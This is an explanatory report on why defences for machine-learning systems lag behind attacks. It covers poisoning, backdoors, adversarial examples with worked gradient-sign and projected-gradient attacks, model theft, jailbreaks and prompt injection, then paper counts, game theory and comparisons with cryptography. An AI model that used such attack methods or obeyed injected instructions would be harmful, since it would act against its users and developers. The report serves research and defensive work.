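# Why defences for machine-learning systems lag behind attacks, and what defending them would require

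## What does it mean to attack or defend a machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and what their builders can do about it. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, the vision software of self-driving cars and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and software agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

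### Models, losses and gradients

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It turns an input x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each type of road sign. A large neural network, which is a model that chains many layers of simple arithmetic, can have billions of parameters, too many to set by hand.

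Training sets the model's parameters. The developer collects examples together with the right answers, or labels, and chooses a loss, a number that is close to zero when the model's output fits the label and grows as the output gets worse. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the examples small. The training program computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

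An attacker can use the same method, but hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. For each pixel, this gradient shows whether more or less brightness would push the model towards a mistake. The calculation takes little compute, and many of the best-known attacks start from it.

### Where an attacker can strike

An attacker's earliest opportunity is the training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrate this with a detective story in *Breaking things is easy*, a blog post of December 2016. Moriarty has an accomplice give Sherlock Holmes a pair of unusual boots, waits until the police associate the boots with Holmes, and then commits a crime in an identical pair. A backdoor is a variant in which the attacker plants a pattern in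 the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the wrong answer.

Once the model is in use, the attacker can alter its inputs. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) show two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. They had added a small, precise pattern to the second, and a neural network classified it as a yield sign. Security researchers also call this evasion, a term that suits malware and spam that get past a detector.

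Other attackers want to extract information from a model rather than cause it to make mistakes. In model theft, the attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to practise attacks on the original. An attacker may also try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference), or to recover the records themselves. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, cites a demonstration in which researchers recovered social security numbers from a trained language model.

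Language models have brought two further attacks, both of which work through the input. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives the model to make it produce something its developer has forbidden, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user. Terminology varies, and Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the user as "direct prompting" and attacks through outside material as "indirect prompt injection". Language models need separate treatment partly because there is no agreed measure of a small change to text.

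From here on, this report deals mainly with altered inputs, because most of the evidence concerns them. Attacks of this kind began well before deep learning. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*; the open copy dates from 2017). Late that year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make leading image networks misclassify pictures, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013).

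### Saying what the attacker can do

No system is secure against everything, so a claim of security needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Some attackers only need the system to make a mistake, while others need a particular mistake, which is harder to cause. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who needs the system to mistake him for someone with access to the building. Being mistaken for just any other person would not help him.

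In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Defenders study white-box attacks, though such access may sound unrealistic, to see how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker usually still knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures the developer trained it on.

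That much is often enough for a transfer attack, which the attacker builds on one model and uses against another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Alterations built on one network made a second, smaller network misread 20.3% of the digits, and alterations built on the second made the first misread 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. These rates are modest, but attackers can raise them. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues built images to fool four large networks at once. A fifth network, which was not used to build the images, classified at most 6% of them correctly.

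The last part of a threat model is what the attacker may change. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation bound, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A common bound is 8/255 per pixel. Digital images typically store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and this bound lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel's brightness by at most 8.

Researchers use such a bound to settle what the right answer is, though real attackers have no reason to respect it. If the change is small enough, a picture of a stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign, so researchers can score the model's answer without asking a person to look at every altered image. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game, good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but "not relevant for most practical purposes". His preferred definition of an adversarial example has no size limit.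 Other applications need other limits. In Biggio and colleagues' work on PDF files, the attacker could only add content, because removing it was not feasible.

### The attacker's problem, worked through

With a bound in place, an attack on a classifier becomes a problem in optimisation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in a form that most later work shares:

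maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters, x the original input, y its correct label and δ the change. Under a per-pixel bound ε, a change is allowed if every entry of δ is between −ε and ε. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest.

A linear model shows why small changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose that a model has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means "yield sign". The attacker may change each input by 0.01. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.001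 = 1.0. An image of a stop sign with a score of 0.6 now has a score of −0.4, so the model classifies it as a yield sign.

If the direction of each change is random instead, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. An attacker who chooses the directions moves the score about thirty times as far, and with a million inputs would move it a thousand times as far.

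*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) states the argument in general form. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. The argument also fits a result from Szegedy and colleagues. When they covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

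The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the same plan to any model that has a gradient:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear model above, this is the best plan. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

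A deep network is not linear, so the single step relies on the loss continuing to rise in roughly a straight line. The step often works. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on that explanation by testing its central assumption, that the original and the altered image lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the network's slope changed more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example is therefore a good guide to how the attack works and why random noise is a poor substitute, but it does not establish why deep networks are vulnerable.

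Because the loss surface is curved, it helps to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as projected gradient descent does. The attacker changes each pixel by a small step according to the sign of the gradient, clips any pixel that has moved beyond the bound back to the bound, and repeats from the new point. With a bound of 8/255, for example, a pixel that has moved 9/255 from its original value is clipped to a difference of 8/255. The 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues already followed the same pattern, with a step along the gradient and a return to the permitted distance.

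Such a search could get stuck at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were very close together. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than this method, but conceded that there might be rare inputs, far worse for the model, that the search does not find.

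### Average accuracy, worst-case robustness and the order of moves

Ordinary accuracy is an average over inputs that arise by chance. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, that the theory behind training guarantees a low expected loss on data from the same source as the training examples. Inputs that almost never come from that source barely affect the average, so a model can be wrong on a great many of them and still score close to 100%. An attacker can choose exactly those inputs and, as Goodfellow notes, can send the same successful one repeatedly.

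Worst-case robustness replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss any allowed change to it could produce. The two measures can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network that misread 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits, but a network of the same kind misread 89.4% of digits they had altered with the fast gradient sign method.

Researchers usually measure a defended classifier by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. If a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attacker finds a successful change for 700 of those 940, its accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 24%. A better attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. A defence that merely hides the gradient from the attacker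 (gradient masking) has the same effect. For language models, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal.

Defending a system means changing the model, its training or its surroundings so that attacks within a stated threat model succeed less often. How hard this is depends heavily on who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and in Goodfellow's judgement the defender usually wins. A static evaluation gives the defender the same advantage, because it tests a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In practice, defenders mostly have to move first and then face adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

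Spammers and filter makers were adapting to each other long before neural networks dominated the field. Biggio and Roli describe how filters learned to recognise the text of junk mail, and how spammers began putting that text inside images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random visual noise to defeat it. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate how attackers will respond before releasing a system. At the end of 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that they knew many ways to attack a model but very few to defend one, and hoped this would improve by December 2017.

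## Do published attacks really outnumber defences, and why?

Papernot and Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that they knew many attacks and few defences. Such a gap can mean that researchers publish fewer papers on defence than on attack, that the defences they publish fail when properly tested, or that companies run their systems with little protection, regardless of what defences have been published. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, researchers could publish thousands of defences that all fail, or a handful of good ones that nobody installs. The number of papers is the easiest to measure, though the result depends a good deal on where one looks.

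### Zhang's count

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) starts from 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, surveys in which security researchers organise existing work on a fairly mature topic. One of them, the survey of security and privacy by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, cites 40 papers on attacks and 22 on defences.

Annotators labelled each paper in the reference lists of all 16 surveys by its main contribution. An attack paper finds, demonstrates, improves or evaluates a way to exploit a weakness. A defence paper prevents, detects or limits such exploits, or proves that they cannot succeed. Benchmarks, datasets, surveys and papers with no clear leaning were labelled "other", and Zhang left them out of the analysis. The annotators relied mainly on the title and the survey's description of the paper, and consulted the abstract only when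 unsure. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

The ratio of attacks to defences varied widely by venue. Zhang found 189 attacks and 90 defences at security venues, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. Attacks outnumbered defences at all four leading security conferences, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. AI venues were closer to even overall, with 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 to 1, but the ratio differed sharply between fields. The main machine-learning conferences had more defences than attacks, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. The computer-vision conferences had far more attacks than defences, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV.

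When Zhang sorted the papers by year, there were few on either attacks or defences until about 2015. Attacks began to outnumber defences around 2016, and the difference was largest in 2021. It shrank after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading much into this, because surveys take a long time to write and miss recent work. The earlier widening is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang compares the numbers of papers rather than their ratio. If a field grows from 50 attacks and 40 defences a year to 100 and 80, the difference doubles from 10 to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.25.

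### Redoing the sums

Zhang's appendix gives the figures for each survey, so readers can check how much the result depends on any one of them. Together, the 16 surveys contain 787 attack entries and 563 defence entries, a ratio of 1.40. Removing duplicates lowers the ratio to 1.24, because 143 of the attack entries are repeats, compared with only 45 of the defence entries. Attack papers evidently appear in several surveys more often than defence papers do, which suggests that they are better known, not that there are more of them.

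Two surveys have an outsized effect on the total. Suya and colleagues' survey of black-box attacks contributes 172 attacks and 5 defences. Li and colleagues' survey of certified robustness (proofs that no small change can alter a model's answer) contributes 19 attacks and 162 defences.

| Surveys included | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
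| All 16, duplicates kept | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box attack survey | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified robustness survey | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Leaving out a single survey can therefore move the ratio of attacks to defences from near parity to almost two to one. The direction of the imbalance is more consistent than its size, since attacks outnumber defences in 12 of the 16 surveys (Zhang writes 11, but the appendix shows 12). The median ratio is 1.80.

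The choice of survey topics affects the count more than any arithmetic error. Zhang notes that the five most lopsided surveys each cover one class of attack, while the surveys richest in defences mostly cover one kind of protection. One of those covers differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record. A count based on these surveys' reference lists therefore partly reflects which topics people chose to survey. All 16 surveys also come from security conferences, where attack papers are more common. Some labels are debatable too. Zhang classes tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a model, but people who use them to protect their privacy would call them defences.

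Zhang reports a higher figure, a mean of 2.15 attacks per defence, for a further set of surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and language models. The text gives the number of surveys as 21, but the appendix appears to list 24. Zhang recorded a count of attacks for 21 of them, and the mean comes from only 15.

Averaging ratios also inflates the result. If one survey has five attacks and one defence, and another has one attack and five defences, together they contain six of each, but the mean of their ratios, 5 and 0.2, is 2.6. Pooling the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1, and the median of the surveys' ratios is 1.81. Zhang also recorded 14 attacks and 68 defences for one more survey, on methods for making a trained model forget particular data, but gives no ratio for it and does not explain the omission. Including it lowers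 the pooled ratio to 1.45.

### Other counts

A more reliable method is to read everything that a set of conferences published. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues did this for the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They found 88 papers on attacking or protecting machine learning, of which only 24 considered defences. That is about 2.7 attacks per defence, somewhat more than Zhang's figure for security venues. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) counted only papers on evasion at two of the same conferences in 2023, and found 21 on attacks and 4 on defences.

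The balance between attacks and defences is quite different at machine-learning conferences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from six leading machine-learning and vision venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at the machine-learning venues dealt with defence, and defence was the central topic of 40% at the vision venues. Even if all the other vision papers were attacks, there would be only 1.5 attack papers for every defence paper, far below the ratios of between 4.64 and 17 in Zhang's sample. The extreme figures for vision conferences therefore probably come from the surveys Zhang used, not the conferences.

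*Landseer* (2026) fits this division, although it covers only a selection of published work. Of its 54 defence works, 28 come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and only 7 from the four leading security conferences.

Counts of articles across the whole field are much larger, but they do not separate attacks from defences. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, which a team at Georgetown University maintains, covers English-language articles. For 2019 to 2024 it lists 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning with an author in China, 6,064 with one in the United States and 3,848 with one in India. These are 27%, 18% and 12% of the world total, which is therefore about 33,000. Over the period, output rose by 105% in China and 395% in India and fell by 9% in the United States. These figures do not show which country does more to protect its systems, and the Observatory warns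 against judging who is ahead by research output alone.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, kept a narrower list of papers on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. A research group announced in Waseda University's *New pages* that it was continuing the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, and by 1 September 2026 the Waseda page had 2,806 more. This list also doesn't label papers as attacks or defences.

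The attack literature is large, but it is misleading to call the defence literature small. If the highest ratio in the table above, 1.92 attacks per defence, held for Carlini's original list, and every entry were either an attack or a defence, about a third of the entries, some 4,700 papers, would still be defences. The leading security conferences did publish little on defences, with 24 papers in three years considering them. Across the whole field, the evidence suggests that attack papers moderately outnumber defence papers, but nobody has measured the gap well.

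### Why researchers might prefer to publish attacks

Zhang attributes the surplus of attacks largely to how researchers earn credit. A researcher can publish an attack by finding a new weakness or by applying a known technique to a new target, so every newly released model creates opportunities for more papers. For example, Meeus and colleagues observed a surge of papers on membership inference after the GPT language models were released, though they thought many relied on flawed tests. By contrast, reviewers want evidence that a new defence withstands adaptive attacks.

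Zhang argues that reviewers also hold defences to a higher standard of proof than attacks. They count an attack as successful if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but they expect a defence to work on many models and datasets without making the system much slower or less accurate. Zhang's example comes from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their data. An attacker who intercepts a gradient can try to reconstruct the training examples used to compute it. Such attacks often work best when the gradient comes from a single example, but a convincing defence has to work on the larger batches that developers normally use.

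Eykholt and colleagues use an attack paper from USENIX Security 2023 to show how lenient reviewers can be. The paper attacked a model that detects suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who wanted to open a patient's record unnoticed and made other requests as cover. The paper assumed that this person knew everything about the detection model, which medical staff are unlikely to know. Even in the version where the attacker had limited knowledge of the access log, they needed accurate knowledge of 30% of a week's entries, or 24,749 requests. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe 140.

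They contrast this with two defence papers that reviewers rejected at ICLR 2020. One reviewer dismissed the first paper's method as "merely a clever version of gradient masking", a way of hiding the gradient. A reviewer of the second asked for tests against adaptive attacks. Its authors had already run such tests and asked how to design better ones, but received no answer. Eykholt and colleagues do not claim that either defence worked, and the reviewers had reason to be suspicious, since researchers had already broken many published defences. Zhang's figures also show slightly more defences than attacks at ICLR, so the conference hardly shuts defences out.

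Reviewing can also push authors to claim too much. Carlini wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that practically any paper claiming strong results under all threat models is wrong. He would rather see researchers make a small improvement and test it well.

Attack papers are easier to present, according to Zhang, because they show how a system people trusted fails. Researchers presenting a defence claim that none of the attacks tried so far has worked, but anyone can later find one that does. Defences are also harder to prove because, as Duddu and colleagues found, protecting a model against one threat can leave it more exposed to another. Zhang suspects that this difference also affects prestige. Researchers may remember an attack as a discovery about how models behave, even after the exploit stops working, but they tend to see a defence as a temporary repair.

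Cost also pushes researchers towards attacks rather than defences. Horváth and colleagues describe attacks that recover a neural network from physical traces of the chip it runs on, such as the chip's power use. A university laboratory can carry out these attacks with fairly accessible equipment. Preventing them may require a redesigned chip, which few academics can build and ship.

Companies may have good defences that they choose not to publish. Nayan and colleagues, who surveyed the theft of models stored on users' own devices, wrote that they knew of no defence from industry for several kinds of threat. Zhang takes this as a sign of how little companies disclose, not as proof that they have no defences. If Zhang is right, a count of papers understates defensive work. Companies do publish modestly, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures. Microsoft, the company that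 published the most, had 140 articles in six years, against 545 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But those totals include papers on attacks and exclude any work the companies didn't publish.

These explanations are plausible, but Zhang supports them mostly with remarks from other surveys and does not test them. The difference between venues comes closest to a test. NeurIPS has more defences than attacks, while USENIX Security has 3.5 attacks per defence. Defending a model is equally hard wherever the work is published, so difficulty alone cannot explain this difference. It must depend partly on what reviewers accept or what authors choose to submit. Authors' choices could explain much of it, because many defences are new ways of training a model and so fit naturally at a machine-learning conference. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* notes that adversarial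 training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, and provable defences stand out at these conferences. Finding out whether reviewers treat defences more harshly would require comparing acceptance rates for the two kinds of submission, but the available counts cover only accepted papers.

### Would more defence papers help?

One objection to Zhang's argument is that defenders have to know the threats before they can deal with them. If researchers are still discovering how AI systems fail, we should expect more attack papers than defence papers, and defences designed too early may give only false comfort. Attack research can also save defenders wasted effort. For example, Du and colleagues found that some attacks on federated learning were less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested.

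Zhang accepts this for young subfields but not for adversarial examples, membership inference or model theft, which researchers have studied for years. Zhang argues that one more attack in these areas is probably worth less than better protection. Zhang adds that if the surplus of attacks were typical of an early stage, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew. This second argument is weaker because the surplus was measured in numbers of papers, and it would grow in any expanding field even if the ratio of attacks to defences stayed constant. Developers also keep releasing new kinds of system, and each one starts a new round of discovery.

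Another objection is that machine-learning systems lack working protection, and that more papers will not supply it. Organisations may ignore a known defence because it slows the system down, lowers accuracy or needs new hardware. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* lends this objection some support, finding that academics usually test their methods in laboratories under unrealistic threat models, and that far less work deals with deploying and monitoring AI systems than with designing them. Eykholt and colleagues make a related point about IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available collection of defences. All 31 of its defences against evasion either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more robust, and none uses the rest of the system to stop an attacker.

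Zhang concedes that deployment may be the real bottleneck in some areas, and therefore widens the proposal beyond research papers to include engineering, maintenance, secure hardware and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. But Zhang does not think private measures can replace public research, because outsiders cannot check them or build on them. Zhang leaves open which incentives would produce more public research.

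## Why is one failure easier to find than all failures are to exclude?

Researchers who build a defence also face a harder task than those who try to break it. An attacker can prove that a model fails under some allowed change to an input by producing one altered photograph, which anyone can check by running the model once. The defender has to show that no allowed change to any input makes the model fail, and no collection of correctly classified photographs can prove that.

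### Too many inputs and too little theory

In their 2017 blog post *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot gave two reasons why it is so hard to rule out every failure of a machine-learning model. One is the number of possible inputs. A defended model has to give a good answer to all of them, but developers train and test it on very few. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. If an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, each can take as many as 17 levels, so a single picture has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, or about 10^3,780.

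Testing a random sample of the 10^3,780 altered versions can't rule out failures. If a million randomly chosen versions cause no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million of all the versions do. That could still leave an enormous number of failures, and an attacker doesn't search for them at random.

The other reason is that researchers have little theory about the solutions to the attacker's optimisation problem. For a simple enough model, theory makes testing unnecessary. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs, the attacker could lower the score by at most 1.0, so every stop sign that scores above 1.0 is safe from every allowed change. Deep networks have no such simple formula. If a gradient search finds no successful change, one may still exist elsewhere, so even Mądry and colleagues' search from 100,000 starting points did not prove that there was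 none.

Goodfellow and Papernot compared the result to a game of whack-a-mole. Developers who used adversarial training at the time usually trained on single-step attacks, which take little computation. The trained model normally resisted new attacks of that kind, but multi-step attacks usually still fooled it. Developers lacked a defence that would hold up when attackers responded by changing their method.

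The same problem exists throughout computer security. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but years without one don't show it is secure, because attackers may not have found the flaw yet. So experience can refute the claim that a protection is sufficient, but never the claim that it is necessary. To refute the rule that a password needs more than six characters, for example, someone would have to find a shorter one that nobody will ever guess. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but someone could still guess it. Lists of recommended protections therefore tend to grow, because new attacks can add an item and no observation can remove one.

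*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to suggest that defenders can still make progress if they treat a security claim like a scientific theory and revise it whenever someone finds a counterexample. Some claims about models are narrower than the ones Herley has in mind, and a mathematical proof can settle them without waiting to see whether a future attack succeeds. One such claim is that no change within a given bound alters a particular model's answer on a particular picture.

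### The order of play

How well a defence works also depends on what each side knows when it chooses. Suppose that a defender has two defences and an attacker has two attacks, with these invented chances that the attack succeeds:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Defence 2 | 80% | 20% |

A team that tests only against attack A will choose defence 1 and report that it is 90% safe. An attacker who learns this uses attack B and succeeds 90% of the time. If the team switches to defence 2, the attacker goes back to attack A and succeeds 80% of the time. So an attacker who can see the defence succeeds at least 80% of the time. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could answer attack A with defence 1 and attack B with defence 2, and the attacker would succeed at most 20% of the time.

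Neither the attacker nor the defender has a choice it would want to keep once the other side knew it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) describes this as a game with no pure Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices in which each is the best reply to the other.

The defender can do better by choosing at random and hiding the result. If the defender picks defence 1 with probability q, the attacker's chances of success are:

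attack A: 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.7q

attack B: 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

These are equal when q = 3/7, where both attacks succeed 50% of the time. At any other value of q, one of the attacks succeeds more often than that. Knowing that q is 3/7 doesn't help the attacker, as long as the defender hides which defence is in use. The attacker can also guarantee a 50% success rate by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B, so neither side can improve on 50% by changing its plan alone.

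*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example of the same effect with two simple classifiers. An attacker can make either one wrong every time, but choosing between them at random reduces the error rate to 3/4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) notes that the defender's equilibrium strategy minimises the worst loss that any attacker can impose. The defender therefore doesn't have to assume that the attacker is clever or even rational.

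*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) fills in such a table with leading published attacks and defences and solves the game by linear programming. The table can include only known attacks, however. If someone develops an attack C that succeeds 70% of the time against both defences, the attacker's success rate in the invented game rises from 50% to 70%, whatever the defender does.

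### What repetition does

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The defender in the game has reduced p to 50%, but an attacker who makes five attempts still has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of getting through at least once. Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the defender would have to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

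The formula can greatly overstate the danger when attempts are not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed input doesn't help the attacker. Or suppose an attack always works on half of all systems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but five attempts on a randomly chosen system still have only a 50% chance of producing a success.

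Assuming that attempts are independent understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. In the invented game, an attacker who tries twice has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once if the defender makes a new random choice each time. But if the defender chooses once and keeps the result, the attacker can try A and then B, one of which will suit the defence in place. The chance of success then rises to 87%, if the two attempts are otherwise independent.

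Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a limit of three attempts would hold the attacker's overall chance to 27%, unless the attacker could open another account.

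### What a defender can keep secret

Only the random choice in the game has to stay secret. This is close to a rule that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 article on military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers don't have to publish their method, but they should assume that it will leak. A key is easy to replace after a leak, whereas replacing the design means changing every device that uses it.

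Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks because a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it can become useless everywhere after one leak. But Kerckhoffs's principle fits machine learning awkwardly. Evtimov and colleagues note that publishing a model makes stronger attacks possible, since black-box attackers usually need many more attempts. They found that designers preferred to keep their systems obscure.

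Keeping a model's parameters secret slows attackers down, but parameters work poorly as a secret key because training a replacement model is expensive and the new model may share the old one's weaknesses. An attacker can also work without the parameters by developing an attack on another model and transferring it to the target.

### How cryptographers escape the same problem

Cryptographers face the same asymmetry, since one practical attack is enough to break a cipher. But Goodfellow and Papernot judged that defenders have the advantage in cryptography, under reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation.

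The formula for repeated attempts shows how large this advantage can be. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Someone who tried a trillion of them every second for a billion years would have roughly one chance in ten billion of finding the right one. One more digit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. With a good cipher, a wrong key also gives no hint of how close the guess was, whereas a classifier that reports probabilities shows the attacker whether each small change has helped.

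All of this assumes that no shortcut is much faster than guessing. Cryptographers have not proved this for the ciphers in common use, and trust these ciphers largely because many experts have tried to break them and failed. The proofs cryptographers do have depend on assumptions. Herley gives the example of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a way for two people to agree on a secret over a public line, which is secure if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it appears.

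An attacker may also do something that the proof does not cover. The US standards institute NIST described such a case in its *Status Report on the First Round* of a competition to choose a new encryption standard. The designers of one candidate, DFC, had proved that part of it protected against some forms of attack. Other researchers then attacked simplified versions of DFC with methods outside the proof's mathematical model. The designers replied that the proof still added some security, but conceded that it was not a complete defence.

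Software that has been proved secure can also turn out to be vulnerable. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* gives the example of the operating-system kernel seL4. Murray and colleagues proved that information in seL4 could flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the processors that run such software, which let information flow where the policy did not allow it.

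### Why ordinary software is easier to repair

Outside cryptography, the record is much less encouraging. Adi Shamir, co-inventor of the RSA cipher, predicted in 2002 that "non-crypto security will remain a mess" (quoted in a talk by Herley).

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used a calculation to show why finding one failure is easier than excluding them all. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Testing then uncovers about one bug every thousand hours. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. Defenders who test for 10 million hours find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that they have found the attacker's bug. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his own assumptions lead to the lower figures.

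Anderson also describes ways to avoid this problem. A single change may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents one common kind of memory error. Or designers can make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find every bug in it.

Better tools for finding bugs may help too. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla argued that attackers had long had the advantage because they needed only one flaw, but that the flaws are finite and defenders can now find them all. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that the fixes reach users quickly.

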